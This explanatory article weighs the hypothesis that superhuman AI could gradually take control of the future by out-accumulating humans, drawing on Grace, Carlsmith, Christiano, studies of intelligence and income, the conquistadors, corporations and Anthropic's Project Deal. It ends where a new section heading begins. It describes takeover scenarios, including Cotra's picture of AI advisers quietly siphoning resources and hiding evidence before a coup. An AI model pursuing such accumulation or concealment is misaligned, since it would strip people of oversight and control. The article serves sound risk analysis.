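# Would AI systems gradually gain control of the future by out-accumulating humans?

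## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

The gradual route is a hypothesis about how people could lose control of the long-run future to artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems far more intelligent than any person would gain money, computing hardware, energy, land and other resources faster than people do, year after year, until they had enough to decide what happens. This would not require a battle or coup. The hypothesis is one branch of a larger argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Writers on AI safety have debated that argument since the 2000s, often with the fast route in mind, another branch in which a superhuman AI quickly destroys or overpowers humanity.

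### Grace's statement of the argument

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Katja Grace (2022) set out both branches to look for flaws in them. Grace works at AI Impacts, a research project on the likely effects of advanced AI. She assembled the three-part argument from her reading and many conversations in the field.

If people build superhuman AI, any given system will probably have goals, because customers will pay for systems that can pursue an objective to completion, and training may also produce goals that nobody planned. Those goals will probably be so bad for people that a world which fulfilled them would be worth about as much as an empty universe. Grace gives several reasons for expecting this: nobody can write down what humans value, nobody has a procedure for giving a trained system a chosen goal, and some dangerous goals,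 such as maximising a company's revenue, would serve the systems' owners well for a while. Such systems together, on the scale that people are likely to build, could take control of the future away from humans.

Grace offers two grounds for that last part, either of which would be enough. On the fast route, an AI system wins because it can design extremely powerful technology or out-scheme everyone, perhaps after a cycle of improving itself. On the gradual route, she writes, "Superhuman AI would gradually come to control the future via accruing power and resources." She argues that power and resources would be more available to AI systems than to humans on average, because the AI systems would be far more intelligent. Since this claim is about group averages, it could hold even if some people went on out-earning most AI systems, as long as AI systems as a whole kept gaining on people as a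 whole.

Grace does not think the argument succeeds as it stands. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she cannot see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already addresses her objections, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them.

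AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024), a later wiki page with Grace as its main author, states the argument more precisely. It defines superhuman AI as systems at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks and much better at some. It also explicitly assumes that nobody takes further special action against the risk, since its purpose is to inform decisions about whether to act. That assumption matters more on the gradual route than on the fast one, because a process that lasts for decades gives people many chances to intervene. For the conclusion to hold, it is enough that AI systems take the future out of human hands and the result is something nobody wanted, even the systems themselves.

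### How the gradual route differs from the fast one

The fast route requires at least one AI system that is able to defeat humanity, but the gradual route does not. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) points out that chimpanzees have no say in how the world goes, even though no single person or institution rules it. Many AI systems of similar strength, competing and sometimes cooperating with one another, could leave people in the same position.

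The AI systems would also not have to hide a plan until the moment it could succeed, because there might be no such moment. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, told Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP that in his default picture people hardly resist, and the world will "gradually drift off the rails" as they understand less and less of what is going on. He compared them to a very rich person who gives orders to subordinates, sees nothing come of them, and never finds out whom to hold to account.

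AI systems could accumulate power without breaking any law. Carlsmith says that a power-seeking AI system might hack or steal, but he notes that its main route to power could be peaceful, such as selling goods and services that people want. It could then invest the money it earned and pay people to work for it, as successful companies do.

These differences change which objections matter. The doubt that any machine could go from human level to world-beating within weeks is an objection only to the fast route. But the gradual route requires AI systems to keep an advantage over humans for a long period, during which people can see what is happening and change the rules.

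The two routes can also combine. In a 2023 passage quoted on the AI Impacts wiki, Ajeya Cotra imagines a time when AI advisers and employees make most business, government and military decisions and people rubber-stamp them. Misaligned systems in that position could siphon off resources little by little and hide the evidence, until years of accumulation let them seize control in a sudden, open coup.

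### Earlier and parallel statements

Christiano described an early version of the claim, without a takeover, in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014). He predicted that growth would accelerate, that human wages would fall very far, and that human values would stop being the only thing shaping the future. In the same year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which became the standard statement of the fast route. Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might gain a lead decisive enough to shape the future of life from Earth, and that it would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit. The gradual route relies on the same motive, but the two routes differ in how quickly the system could act on it and how much competition it would face.

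By 2021 Christiano was describing the outcome as a bargain. He told Filan that if AI systems want paperclips (the field's stock example of a pointless goal) and people want human flourishing, the future will be some compromise between the two, and the more competent the AI systems are, the worse the terms will be for people. He compared this to a society with ten bad employees for every human, in which the employees do nearly all the work, and he rejected the picture of a single rogue machine. He allowed that social arrangements might still keep the employees from getting what they want, but his best guess was that the more numerous side would get its way.

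Carlsmith's report, the most systematic of these statements, breaks the case into six premises, from the feasibility of capable, planning AI systems to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity, and assigns a probability to each. When he published it, he estimated the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised that to more than 10 percent. Both estimates combine fast and gradual routes, so neither gives the probability of the gradual route alone.

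The AI Impacts wiki lists Bostrom, Christiano, Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the subject, as people who probably endorse the argument. Nathan Young, one of the page's authors, puts his average confidence in these attributions at 80 percent. The attributions are to the argument as a whole, and there is less agreement on the gradual route than the list suggests. Bostrom's passage describes the fast route, Christiano's fits the gradual one, and Yudkowsky's concerns only the danger of any AI that predicts well and steers towards outcomes people do not want.

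Several arguments reach a similar conclusion from different premises, and *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) lists them separately. One reasons from humans' dominance over other animals to AI's dominance over humans. Another holds that AI systems will come to make better decisions than people, so people will leave most decisions to them, like a child monarch with able advisers. A related argument is gradual disempowerment. In Zvi Mowshowitz's account, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, people voluntarily hand over more and more power even if every AI system does what its user wants. The gradual route, as Grace states it, instead concerns AI systems that have their own goals and gain the means to pursue them.

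### Power, resources, control and misalignment

Grace complained that the argument's key words are vague. She wrote that control in particular is hard to define, and that the argument seems to assume it is zero-sum, although one party can gain control without another losing any. She guessed that someone could clear up the confusion without damaging the argument, but left that to others.

Resources are things that someone can own or use to get results, such as money, computing hardware, energy, land and machines. Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants, including against the wishes of others. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates two ideas that this definition combines. "Power-to" is the capacity to do things, and "power-over" is the capacity to make someone else do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains a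 great deal of power-to, and so do the patients. But whenever one party has illegitimate power-over, another party is subject to it.

Bales uses the distinction to argue that even if AI systems gain power-to, it does not follow that people will lose anything. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and the like help with almost any goal, which is a claim only about power-to. Concluding that people will lose something requires a further step, and Bales suggests two possibilities. AI systems might take scarce resources, leaving less for people, or they might use their new abilities to control people or to remake the world in ways that suit people badly.

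Control of the future means having the deciding influence over how the long run turns out. People have it now in the sense Toby Ord describes in an extract from *The Precipice* published in Nautilus, where he writes that humanity can choose its future and that chimpanzees and blackbirds cannot. Deciding influence is closer to zero-sum than capability is. Two parties can both become more capable, but they cannot both have the final say if they want incompatible things done with the same planet.

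An AI system is misaligned if achieving its aims would conflict with what people want. Carlsmith distinguishes this from ordinary error. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price was still trying to do its job, whereas a misaligned system is like an employee who steals from the firm. Aims can conflict even if they seem compatible. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two aims conflict if there is too little energy to finish both projects.

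### Poorer, or only less important?

The gradual route could leave people destitute or richer than they have ever been. Suppose people own all of an economy worth 100 units, and some decades later they own 500 units of an economy worth 10,000. They have five times as much wealth, but their share has fallen from 100 percent to 5 percent. Rising living standards therefore would not prove that people remained in charge. Wealth is only a rough measure of influence, though, since a group with a small share might still hold a veto through law or force.

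Bales names the two kinds of loss. "Incapacitation" means people can no longer build good lives for themselves because they lack food, shelter or freedom. "Disenfranchisement" means humanity no longer influences the course of civilisation. He describes a future in which people keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society on it, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which humans have no say. The AI systems might leave Earth alone because they care a little about people, or because people have weapons that would do too much damage in a fight over it.

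Whether that future is a disaster depends on how much one values what humanity could have done with the rest of the galaxy. Bales leaves the question open. Christiano, who measures existential risk by how much of humanity's potential is lost, would count most of that potential as lost. Someone who cares mainly about whether people on Earth are safe and well off could reasonably call it a success, but would still have to ask how long it would last once people depended on the restraint of others.

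### Two theses about who gains

Grace noticed that the argument conflates two claims about how control shifts over time, which she illustrates with two people, Charlotte and David. The first, which one might call the head-start thesis, is that if Charlotte has more control than David now, she will tend to have an even larger share later. The second, the intelligence thesis, is that if Charlotte is more intelligent than David, she will have a greater share later even if David has more of everything else. Grace finds both claims questionable and says she knows of no reason to expect intelligence to eventually outweigh other advantages.

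The head-start thesis, that "the strong get stronger", initially counts against AI systems taking over. People hold nearly all the money, land, offices and legal rights, so if this thesis were the whole story, they would pull further ahead. The gradual route therefore depends, at least at first, on the intelligence thesis: AI systems' superior ability has to outweigh an enormous disadvantage in everything else. The head-start thesis would favour AI systems only after they had the larger share, and it would then make the change hard to reverse. The two theses are easy to confuse because "the strong get stronger" sounds like support for an AI takeover from the start.

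The intelligence thesis implies eventual AI control only if the gains from greater intelligence don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the share held by AI systems rises from 1 percent to 1.5, then to 1.75, then to 1.875, with each gain half the size of the one before. Their share would grow in every period but never reach 2 percent. Gains could shrink in this way, leaving AI systems far short of control, if the easy opportunities run out or if others adapt.

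### What the argument needs

AI Impacts says that whether the argument succeeds is a quantitative question, which depends on how much misaligned AI there is and how much smarter it is than everyone else. For the gradual route, the relevant quantities fall under six conditions. If any one of them fails, AI systems would not gain control in the gradual way Grace describes, though people might still lose influence in some other way.

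1. Intelligence yields power. Being much more intelligent has to bring a substantial advantage in gaining resources and influence, even for a party that starts with little money, few allies and no legal standing.
2. The advantage compounds. Gains have to produce further gains, and keep doing so until they add up to a deciding share.
3. People cannot match the advantage with tools. The relevant rival is a person or a company equipped with the best AI that works on request, so AI systems acting for themselves have to outdo that combination.
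4. AI systems can hold what they gain. If the proceeds of their work go to human owners, who can also switch the systems off, then highly productive AI makes those owners powerful.
5. AI systems want power and do not cancel one another out. Enough of them need goals that reward accumulation over long periods, and their rivalry must not leave people holding the balance.
6. People do not stop the process. They would have to miss what was happening, fail to agree on a response, find the benefits too good to give up, or act after they had lost the means to enforce a decision.

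## Has greater intelligence brought greater power among people, species and organisations?

The gradual route works only if being much more intelligent makes it much easier to gain power and resources. No AI system is yet as capable as any human at nearly all tasks, so most of the evidence comes from cases that don't involve AI. In these cases, humans dominate other animals, some people are cleverer than others, small armies have beaten large empires, and companies can do things that no individual can.

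### Humans and other animals

People are weaker than chimpanzees and slower than horses, yet what happens to both species now depends largely on human decisions. Writers who expect AI systems to dominate people in the same way attribute humans' power over other species to intelligence.

Carlsmith calls the analogy suggestive but far from airtight, in a passage that BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, reprints in a collection of arguments about catastrophic risk. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, he writes, but have never controlled the fate of mice. Grace makes the same point about elephants and gnats. If power rose steadily with intelligence, more intelligent species would have at least some control over less intelligent ones at every level. In fact only humans have such control, and one case is not enough to tell whether it comes from intelligence or from something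 else that only humans have.

Carlsmith adds that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people decide how to build AI systems and what to let them do.

### Shared knowledge

Grace thinks this other factor is shared knowledge. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks, furniture and electronics delivered from other continents. The intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them produced most of what Bob enjoys, and his own contributed very little. Bob also benefits from much better coordination, since he can use banks and instant messaging, while Alice had only an occasional meeting between tribes.

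The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the scientific case for this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). People copy what others know, improve some of it and pass it on, until the group has skills that no member could have invented alone. Researchers call this process cumulative culture. One of Henrich's examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern eaten by the local Yandruwandha people, but they did not follow the Yandruwandha method of preparing it, which makes it safe, and Burke and Wills both died. Henrich also cites tests in which toddlers did about as well as chimpanzees at reasoning about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from a demonstration.

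The cumulative-culture explanation of human power still depends partly on intelligence, because learning from others is itself a mental ability, and one that chimpanzees largely lack. But it implies that an AI system with the intelligence of one human and nothing else would be in Alice's position. To do better, it would need access to what humanity already knows, and AI systems get much of that from the text they train on. Some knowledge is harder to acquire, such as the habits people pick up by living among others, or the designers' work built into a factory, which even its owner could not write down. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will nevertheless be better than people at both absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating. If she is right, her objection corrects the reasoning behind the AI argument, but AI systems are at least as well placed as that argument assumed.

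The objection is stronger against the idea that one very clever system could leap ahead of everyone. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, and Grace observes that it did not become quick when the mathematician John von Neumann joined. Someone twice as clever as anyone else can sell their work for more, and so buy a larger share of the technology available to everybody, but they do not get technology that is twice as good.

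This is a serious problem for the fast route, but much less of one for the gradual route, which only needs AI systems to keep obtaining larger shares. The problem for the gradual route is that a share depends on its holder's place in society. Bob would have far less power if he lost his job, his citizenship or his right to own things, and people can choose not to give AI systems any of these.

### Income, wealth and political office

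People in the same society draw on roughly the same stock of knowledge, so comparing them gives some idea of what extra intelligence adds. *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) used a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. The 7,403 people studied had taken an aptitude test that researchers often treat as a measure of IQ, and in 2004 they answered questions about their finances. Each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, after holding various other factors constant. At that rate, a person with an IQ of 130 (the top 2 percent) would earn about $7,000 to $18,500 more a year than a person of average IQ. A textbook chart, Macmillan's *Smart and rich?*, gives the correlation between test score and later income as 0.30, so differences in score account for about 9 percent of the variation in income.

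Zagorsky found no strong relationship between IQ and wealth, according to Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007). This is the more awkward result for the gradual route, which depends on accumulating resources rather than earning a good salary. Zagorsky could not explain the difference between the income and wealth results from his data, though he thought it likely that people with high IQs save less than others. That explanation, if correct, might not apply to an AI system that reinvested everything it earned.

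Intelligence could have a stronger effect at the very top, where people have real influence, than averages over a whole population show. Studies from the Nordic countries are useful here because their armies gave cognitive tests to nearly all young men, and researchers can link the scores to later earnings. The studies report results in standard deviations, which measure how far a score lies from the average. Someone one standard deviation above average outscores about 84 percent of people.

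Findings about top earners conflict. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) examined 59,000 Swedish men. Ability and wages rose together over most of the range, but above €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The pattern for prestigious jobs was similar but weaker. Among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament, differences in prestige were unrelated to cognitive ability, according to Linköping University (2023). One explanation, reported by the University of Amsterdam (2023), is that luck and social background play a large part at the top.

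Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö found the opposite in records of more than 350,000 men each from Finland and Norway, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). The top 1 percent of earners scored on average one standard deviation higher in ability than median earners, and ability rose most steeply at the top of the earnings range. Some high scorers earned very little, but almost no top earners had very low scores. In an earlier draft on the Finnish data, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), Terviö called the reason for the difference from Sweden a mystery. His data capped the highest wages, which would tend to hide a steep rise at the top rather than create one.

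The Finnish and Norwegian samples are much larger, which is a reason to give them more weight. But the disagreement matters less for the question of power than it seems to, because the best-paid people are clever but don't include most of the cleverest people. Even in Finland, where the curve is steepest at the top, the average test score of the top 1 percent of earners was only at about the 80th percentile.

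Running a large company is closer to power than earning a high wage is. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, uses data on 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom had been chief executives. The median head of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability and in the top 0.1 percent for income. Psychologists' ratings of qualities such as persistence and emotional stability predicted who would become a chief executive better than cognitive ability did. When the researchers combined both measures with height, the median large-company head was in the top 5 percent. But more than a hundred times as many men in managerial jobs scored higher on the combined measure and did not run a large company during the seven years of the study. The three traits together accounted for about a tenth of the extra pay these chief executives received.

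Political office shows a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compared Swedish politicians with the rest of the population. Male mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on a cognitive test, and male members of parliament scored 0.84 above, or about 13 IQ points. Scores rose at each step from unsuccessful candidate to councillor to mayor to member of parliament. Family background does not explain much of this, because elected politicians also outscored their own siblings, by a gap 70 percent as large as their lead over the general population. However, doctors, lawyers and academic social scientists all scored higher than mayors, and the academics had some of the lowest leadership scores of any elite group in the comparison.

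These studies support the claim that intelligence helps people gain money and office, but not that it outweighs everything else. An important limit is that the Nordic test scores cover only men in rich countries with strong public institutions. Elsewhere, intelligence might matter more if inheritance counts for less, or matter less if connections count for more.

Invention may be an exception to these modest effects. Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7 percent of the men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test had filed patents, compared with less than 1 percent of those who scored below the median. If that pattern continued above the human range, AI systems would add far more to technology than to their own wealth, because inventors usually have to sell or license what they invent, and much of the benefit goes to other people.

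### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

An AI system trying to gain power would start with very little, so it matters whether weak parties have ever beaten strong ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, collected three cases where they did in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Cortés took the emperor hostage, lost control of the city in an uprising, escaped with heavy losses, and returned in 1521 to conquer it. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He ambushed and captured the emperor at a meeting. The Spanish then ruled through puppets while they put down rebellions until 1572. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports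 around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents were far richer than Portugal, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with a modest advantage can occasionally take over large parts of the world, even if it starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, knows little about its opponents and is fighting itself. Cortés, for example, was acting illegally and had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. Better weapons are only part of Kokotajlo's explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because Spain and Portugal, unlike their opponents, had been doing this sort of thing for decades.

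Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. One commenter on the post cites an estimate that smallpox killed between 60 and 90 percent of the Inca population within a few years. The disease reached the empire before Pizarro and killed the emperor, whose sons then fought a civil war over the succession. The commenter also points out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had technology no better than that of the Aztecs and Incas. Africans already had immunity to the diseases Europeans carried.

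Kokotajlo first accepted that his lesson might apply only in times of chaos, but he withdrew this caveat after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed. His best evidence that the lesson also applies outside times of chaos is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war. But Afonso was only trying to take and hold ports, and he had more support from home than the other two, so his case is a weaker precedent for ruling an entire society.

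Spaniards made up only roughly 1 percent of Cortés's army in the final assault on Tenochtitlán, with about 1,000 of them alongside somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. The conquest could therefore be described as a revolt by subject peoples that the Spanish joined and then took over. Kokotajlo still counts this in favour of his argument, because recruiting allies is a skill and the Spanish later broke their treaties and ruled the allies as well. He suggests that a human faction with AI advisers might likewise defeat its rivals and then find that the advisers were in charge.

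The argument is weakest where it moves from the conquerors to AI. Nobody in this debate suggests that Spaniards were more intelligent than Aztecs. They had ships, steel, horses, immunity to disease and experience, and Europeans had built up all of these except the immunity over centuries and passed them on. The conquests therefore illustrate the power of accumulated knowledge, which is what Grace says matters, and are little evidence of the effect of intelligence alone. Kokotajlo says only that "perhaps" an AI system's intelligence would serve it as well as experience served the conquerors. The cases establish only that a party that begins with almost none of the resources can win, especially if its opponents are divided.

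### Corporations

Grace tests the argument by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Large corporations pursue goals that only partly match human ones, can do things far beyond any individual, and seek power. The argument for the gradual route therefore implies that they should be taking control of the future from people. Corporations do cause problems, but governments and other organised groups mostly keep those problems under control, and few people consider corporations a threat to humanity's existence. Grace says that if corporations are safe for some reason that doesn't apply to AI, the argument needs to include that reason.

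Corporations have sometimes gained the powers of a government. The British East India Company began as a trading firm, but by the early nineteenth century it had its own army, collected taxes and governed large parts of India. It gained this power over decades through war, alliances and commercial deals, much as AI systems would on the gradual route. But the company depended on a charter from the British state, and in 1858 the British government took over its powers in India. The episode suggests that a corporation can come to rule people when no stronger institution restrains it, and can lose that power when a stronger institution intervenes.

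Jenner and Treutlein reply to Grace that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Each employs a small part of the population, and its employees only partly share its aims and are hard to coordinate. Whether this makes AI more dangerous than corporations depends on which of the differences between them would last.

The most important check on corporations may be that they consist of people. Employees can refuse orders, leak documents, strike or resign, and they have families who must live in the world the company creates. Profits also go to human shareholders, so a corporation that grows rich makes some people rich. AI systems that did a company's work could remove the check that employees provide, since the systems might have no loyalty to humans and no reason to resign. The company's growth would still make some people rich for as long as people owned the systems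 and kept the right to the profits.

Corporations also add skilled people slowly, because they cannot copy the ones they have. A firm with one brilliant engineer has to recruit, train and manage others, and as it grows it spends more of its effort on keeping them working towards the same thing. But anyone with the files and enough hardware can run another copy of an AI system with the same skills. Copies might find it easier to coordinate than strangers do, although they would not necessarily share the same aims once they had different tasks.

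Finally, corporations are subject to law. A government can fine a company, break it up or dissolve it, and the company's ability to own anything depends on courts. At first the law would restrain AI systems at least as much, because they have fewer rights than corporations and people can switch them off. Over a longer period that restraint could weaken, because laws work when officials understand what a company is doing and can act before it has finished. That would be harder with systems that worked much faster than their regulators, and harder still if the regulators relied on similar systems for advice.

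So two of the three restraints on corporations could weaken as AI systems replaced employees, and the third would depend on how well governments kept up. The objection still has some force, because goals that conflict with human interests, combined with abilities beyond any individual's, are evidently not enough for a takeover. The argument for the gradual route must also rely on copying, speed or independence from people.

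### How much room is there above human level?

Greater intelligence can bring an advantage only at tasks that people do not already do about as well as possible. Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom". It varies by task, and she guesses that there is a lot of it in general, but she regards the amount as an open question.

Some tasks leave almost no room for greater intelligence to improve the result. A perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot beat a competent adult who plays carefully. If existing forks already provide 95 percent of the value that any fork could, the cleverest possible designer could improve on them by only about 5 percent. A task can also leave little room for improvement because it is too hard. Weather is chaotic, so tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is worthless, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict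 it.

Other tasks leave a great deal of room to improve on human performance. People are bad at mental arithmetic because they can hold only a few digits in mind, and it was predictable that machines would do it far better. Many tasks are also worth more if finished sooner, so a faster thinker gains a lot when thinking is the slow part, and less when something else is. Grace expects the gain to be smaller in medicine, since a drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse.

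Competitive tasks are harder to classify. A lawyer who improves will win more cases, but not if opposing lawyers improve equally. Grace imagines much better advertisements aimed at people who have become much better at resisting them. She points out that such contests have headroom in the sense that AI systems could beat humans at them, but not in the sense that there is more to win than before.

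The first sense is the relevant one for the gradual route, because control depends on shares, and a party can increase its share without adding to the total. Someone who trades slightly better than everybody else takes a little money from the others on each deal, even if the market produces nothing new. Likewise, a fork that is 5 percent better is of little benefit to diners, but a company that makes the best fork at the same price might take most of the market. Ownership can therefore change a lot even when products can't become much more useful. AI systems would have a smaller advantage over human competitors who had AI tools of similar quality.

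Jenner and Treutlein answer the headroom objection by saying that not every task needs room for improvement. They say two conditions are enough: some valuable tasks have room for improvement, which will give companies a reason to build very powerful systems, and AI systems can become better at taking control than people are at preventing it. They think both conditions clearly hold, and do not argue for them at length because they expect most of their readers to agree. The first is easy to accept, but the second is close to the conclusion in dispute, so a sceptic has no reason to grant it without more argument.

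### Going beyond the human range

Much of the evidence so far comes from comparing parties that differ only modestly in intelligence. Jenner and Treutlein think this is the wrong comparison. Grace asks what a system somewhat more capable than the best human could do, and they reply that nobody will stop at such a system. People want things that are very hard to achieve, such as an end to all disease, and will keep building better systems to get them. Competition will also push people to build better systems. Once one political party uses a powerful AI system to place its advertisements, the other will find it harder to win and will want a better system. They argue that the systems people want will eventually also be capable of taking power.

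This reply answers any objection that depends on AI being only slightly superhuman, because AI systems would eventually cross any fixed threshold if progress remains technically possible. But the threshold is not fixed, because governments and companies would use the same progress to supervise AI systems and defend themselves. The reply also gives little indication of how long the process would take, and people would need time to respond.

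A related reply is that human beings are too similar for studies of them to reveal much. If everyone in a sample has an IQ between 70 and 130, the results cannot show what would happen far outside that range. If the higher of Zagorsky's figures, $616 a year for each IQ point, held for a thousand extra points, it would add $616,000 a year, which is nowhere near enough to control the future. This is a rough illustration rather than a forecast, because IQ scores rank people against one another and have no meaning at such levels, and the Finnish and Norwegian results suggest that the relationship may get steeper. But it does show that extending the trend found among people is not enough to support the gradual route. The relationship would have to become much steeper, or AI systems would need some other advantage.

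Grace doubts that human variation is narrow. In chess, about 2,000 points on the standard rating scale separate the best players from the worst, while estimates of the gap between amateur play and random moves run from 400 to 2,800. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. The human range in chess therefore covers a good part of the scale. But strong players have usually practised for thousands of hours and weak ones have not, so the comparison shows that people vary widely in skill, not how much they vary in the underlying ability to acquire it.

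In other respects people are alike. Everyone has one body, a brain of about the same size and the same number of hours in a day. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher whom BlueDot Impact quotes, argues that AI systems would be free of such limits. Transistors pass signals about four million times faster than neurons, and an artificial network could be many times larger than a brain. A system that gained the full benefit of that speed could do years of human thinking in minutes. The actual gain is likely to be smaller, because one step of thought may take a computer very many operations. But even a system that thought a hundred times faster than a person would have an advantage that no genius has had.

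Copying may matter more, because it bears directly on Grace's claim that one clever mind is no match for a society. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), also quoted by BlueDot Impact, the AI strategist Holden Karnofsky argues that because developing an AI system takes far more computing than running it, whoever developed the first human-level system would already have enough hardware to run many copies. On one model, the hardware would support several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times as many as the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

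The figure depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs to do its work. If each needed ten times as much, there would be a tenth as many copies. A hundred million copies of one worker would also differ somewhat from a society of a hundred million people, since the copies would begin with the same knowledge and blind spots. Ngo expects them to divide difficult problems into parts, as people do, and they could learn different things from then on. But with so many copies, the argument no longer requires any single system to be cleverer than a whole society.

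Grace accepts that AI systems with enough combined capability could take over the world. She writes that systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Where the real total will fall between those extremes, and how quickly it will rise, are empirical questions that the basic argument leaves out. She adds that the relevant quantity is the work AI systems direct at their own goals, because only that work would help them gain power. Most systems may instead spend their time on the tasks people give them.

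Even a small fraction of AI copies could do a lot of work. If 300 million copies were running and one in a thousand pursued its own aims, that would be 300,000 workers, three times as many as Grace counts for the Manhattan Project. But they would be using somebody else's hardware, and the other 299.7 million copies would be working for people, who could assign some of them to look for the 300,000.

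## How well do AI agents earn, bargain and compete today?

Comparisons among people, species and companies give only indirect evidence of how AI systems would fare. Since 2025, AI companies and outside testers have gathered more direct evidence by giving AI agents money and letting them trade. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. None of these agents is superhuman, so the results cannot settle whether AI systems could gain control by gradually out-accumulating humans. But they do show whether more capable agents already get better deals than less capable ones, and how close today's best agents are to covering their own costs.

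### Bargaining over second-hand goods

The best evidence on bargaining comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of AI models, recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025 and set up a market in which Claude bought and sold their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each person's Claude agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

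Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The employees did not learn how the runs differed until the end.

Opus got better prices than Haiku as both a seller and a buyer. On average, it sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying. The mean price was $20.05, so each difference was roughly an eighth of the mean price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the two models sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer, Haiku for $38 and Opus for $65.

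Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be nice to colleagues. These instructions made no measurable difference once Anthropic accounted for the hard bargainers' higher asking prices. The choice of model mattered much more. However, Anthropic cites a 2025 finding by Imas, Lee and Misra that people's prompting strategies do affect how well their agents perform, so the effect of instructions is still uncertain.

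People represented by the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the goods and money they ended up with under Opus, and 11 preferred the Haiku result.

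A sample this small supports the finding about prices better than the finding about noticing. If the two models were equally good at selling, a gap of at least $2.68 would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, and the equivalent figure for buying is 1.5 percent. But Anthropic could compare prices only for items that sold. Opus may also have found keener buyers, in which case the figures overstate its skill at haggling. The split of 17 to 11 is weak evidence either way. A preference for the Opus result would have been statistically significant on the usual test only if at least 20 of the 28 people had shared it, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate preference. The participants were also volunteers from a single company, trading cheap goods with colleagues they knew.

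The price gap is a small, real example of what the intelligence thesis predicts, since people began with the same budget and those with the more capable agent came out ahead. Every agent was a version of Claude, so the experiment does not show how Claude would do against a human haggler. The extra money also went to the employees whom Opus represented, not to Opus itself. If the losing side in such markets tends not to notice, the gap could last a long time, because nobody would have a reason to correct it.

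### From an office fridge to shops and cafés

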